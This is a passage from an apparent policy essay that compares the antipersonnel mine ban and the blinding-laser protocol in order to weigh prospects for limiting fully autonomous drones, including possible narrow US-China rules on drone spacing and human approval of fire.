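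The ban did worst where members faced a hostile non-member. Russia, which is outside the treaty, has laid antipersonnel mines on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine, a member, and in 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations. Five neighbours of Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) announced the same year that they would leave. They decided that keeping their promise had become too dangerous, although members far from any such threat gave up little by keeping theirs.

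An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would probably divide its members in the same way. Ireland and New Zealand could comply without giving up much, but Poland and Ukraine would have to consider the risk of facing an enemy that may already use drones without an operator. Compliance would also be harder to check than under a ban on antipersonnel mines. A mine can be dug up and identified, and its owner can destroy a stockpile in front of witnesses, but an army can hide an unsupervised mode in a drone that it openly owns.

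### Blinding lasers and agreements between major powers

A ban on blinding lasers has lasted better. In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing lasers that could blind, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale, but neither country had fielded them in large numbers. Both later joined the protocol, as did Russia. Nobody has used such weapons on a large scale since, even though the protocol includes no inspections.

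Armies gave up very little under the ban on blinding lasers. They could still use lasers to aim, measure distance, and temporarily dazzle people. A soldier who can blind an enemy can usually shoot him instead, and every army feared that its enemies would use blinding weapons. The states were therefore probably in something close to an assurance game.

Full autonomy is more useful than a blinding laser, and many armies already own most of the parts, but the laser ban can still help states choose what to ban first. States are most likely to give up full autonomy where it adds little to a supervised weapon, such as in attacks on fuel depots or other fixed targets that a person can select before launch. States also banned blinding lasers before armies had built their plans around them, and the chance to do the same with autonomous drones may not last much longer.

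The major powers might find a narrow agreement among themselves easier to reach than a general treaty. It could keep armed drones a set distance from each other's ships in peacetime, or forbid them to return fire without an operator's approval. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships should behave near each other. Breaches of such rules are usually easy to detect, since a captain can see when another ship comes too close.

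If states agreed to a rule on the distance between drones, radar could reveal a breach in minutes, so even a fairly impatient state might comply. A ban on returning fire automatically would be harder to check, because the other side might learn of a violation only when the shooting started. Records of each engagement could then help both governments work out whether a person had ordered the first shot.

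The United States and China have shown some signs of interest in keeping weapons supervised. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to RBC-Ukraine, American officials said in Geneva that President Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons during their meetings at the APEC summit. That is only the American account, and the United States still declined to support a binding treaty.

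A deal between the United States and China would not limit drones in Ukraine, where the use of autonomous weapons has advanced furthest, and it would become harder to sustain if Russia stayed out. An American admiral who trusted China to keep its weapons under human supervision would still have to plan for a Russian fleet that might use fully autonomous ones.
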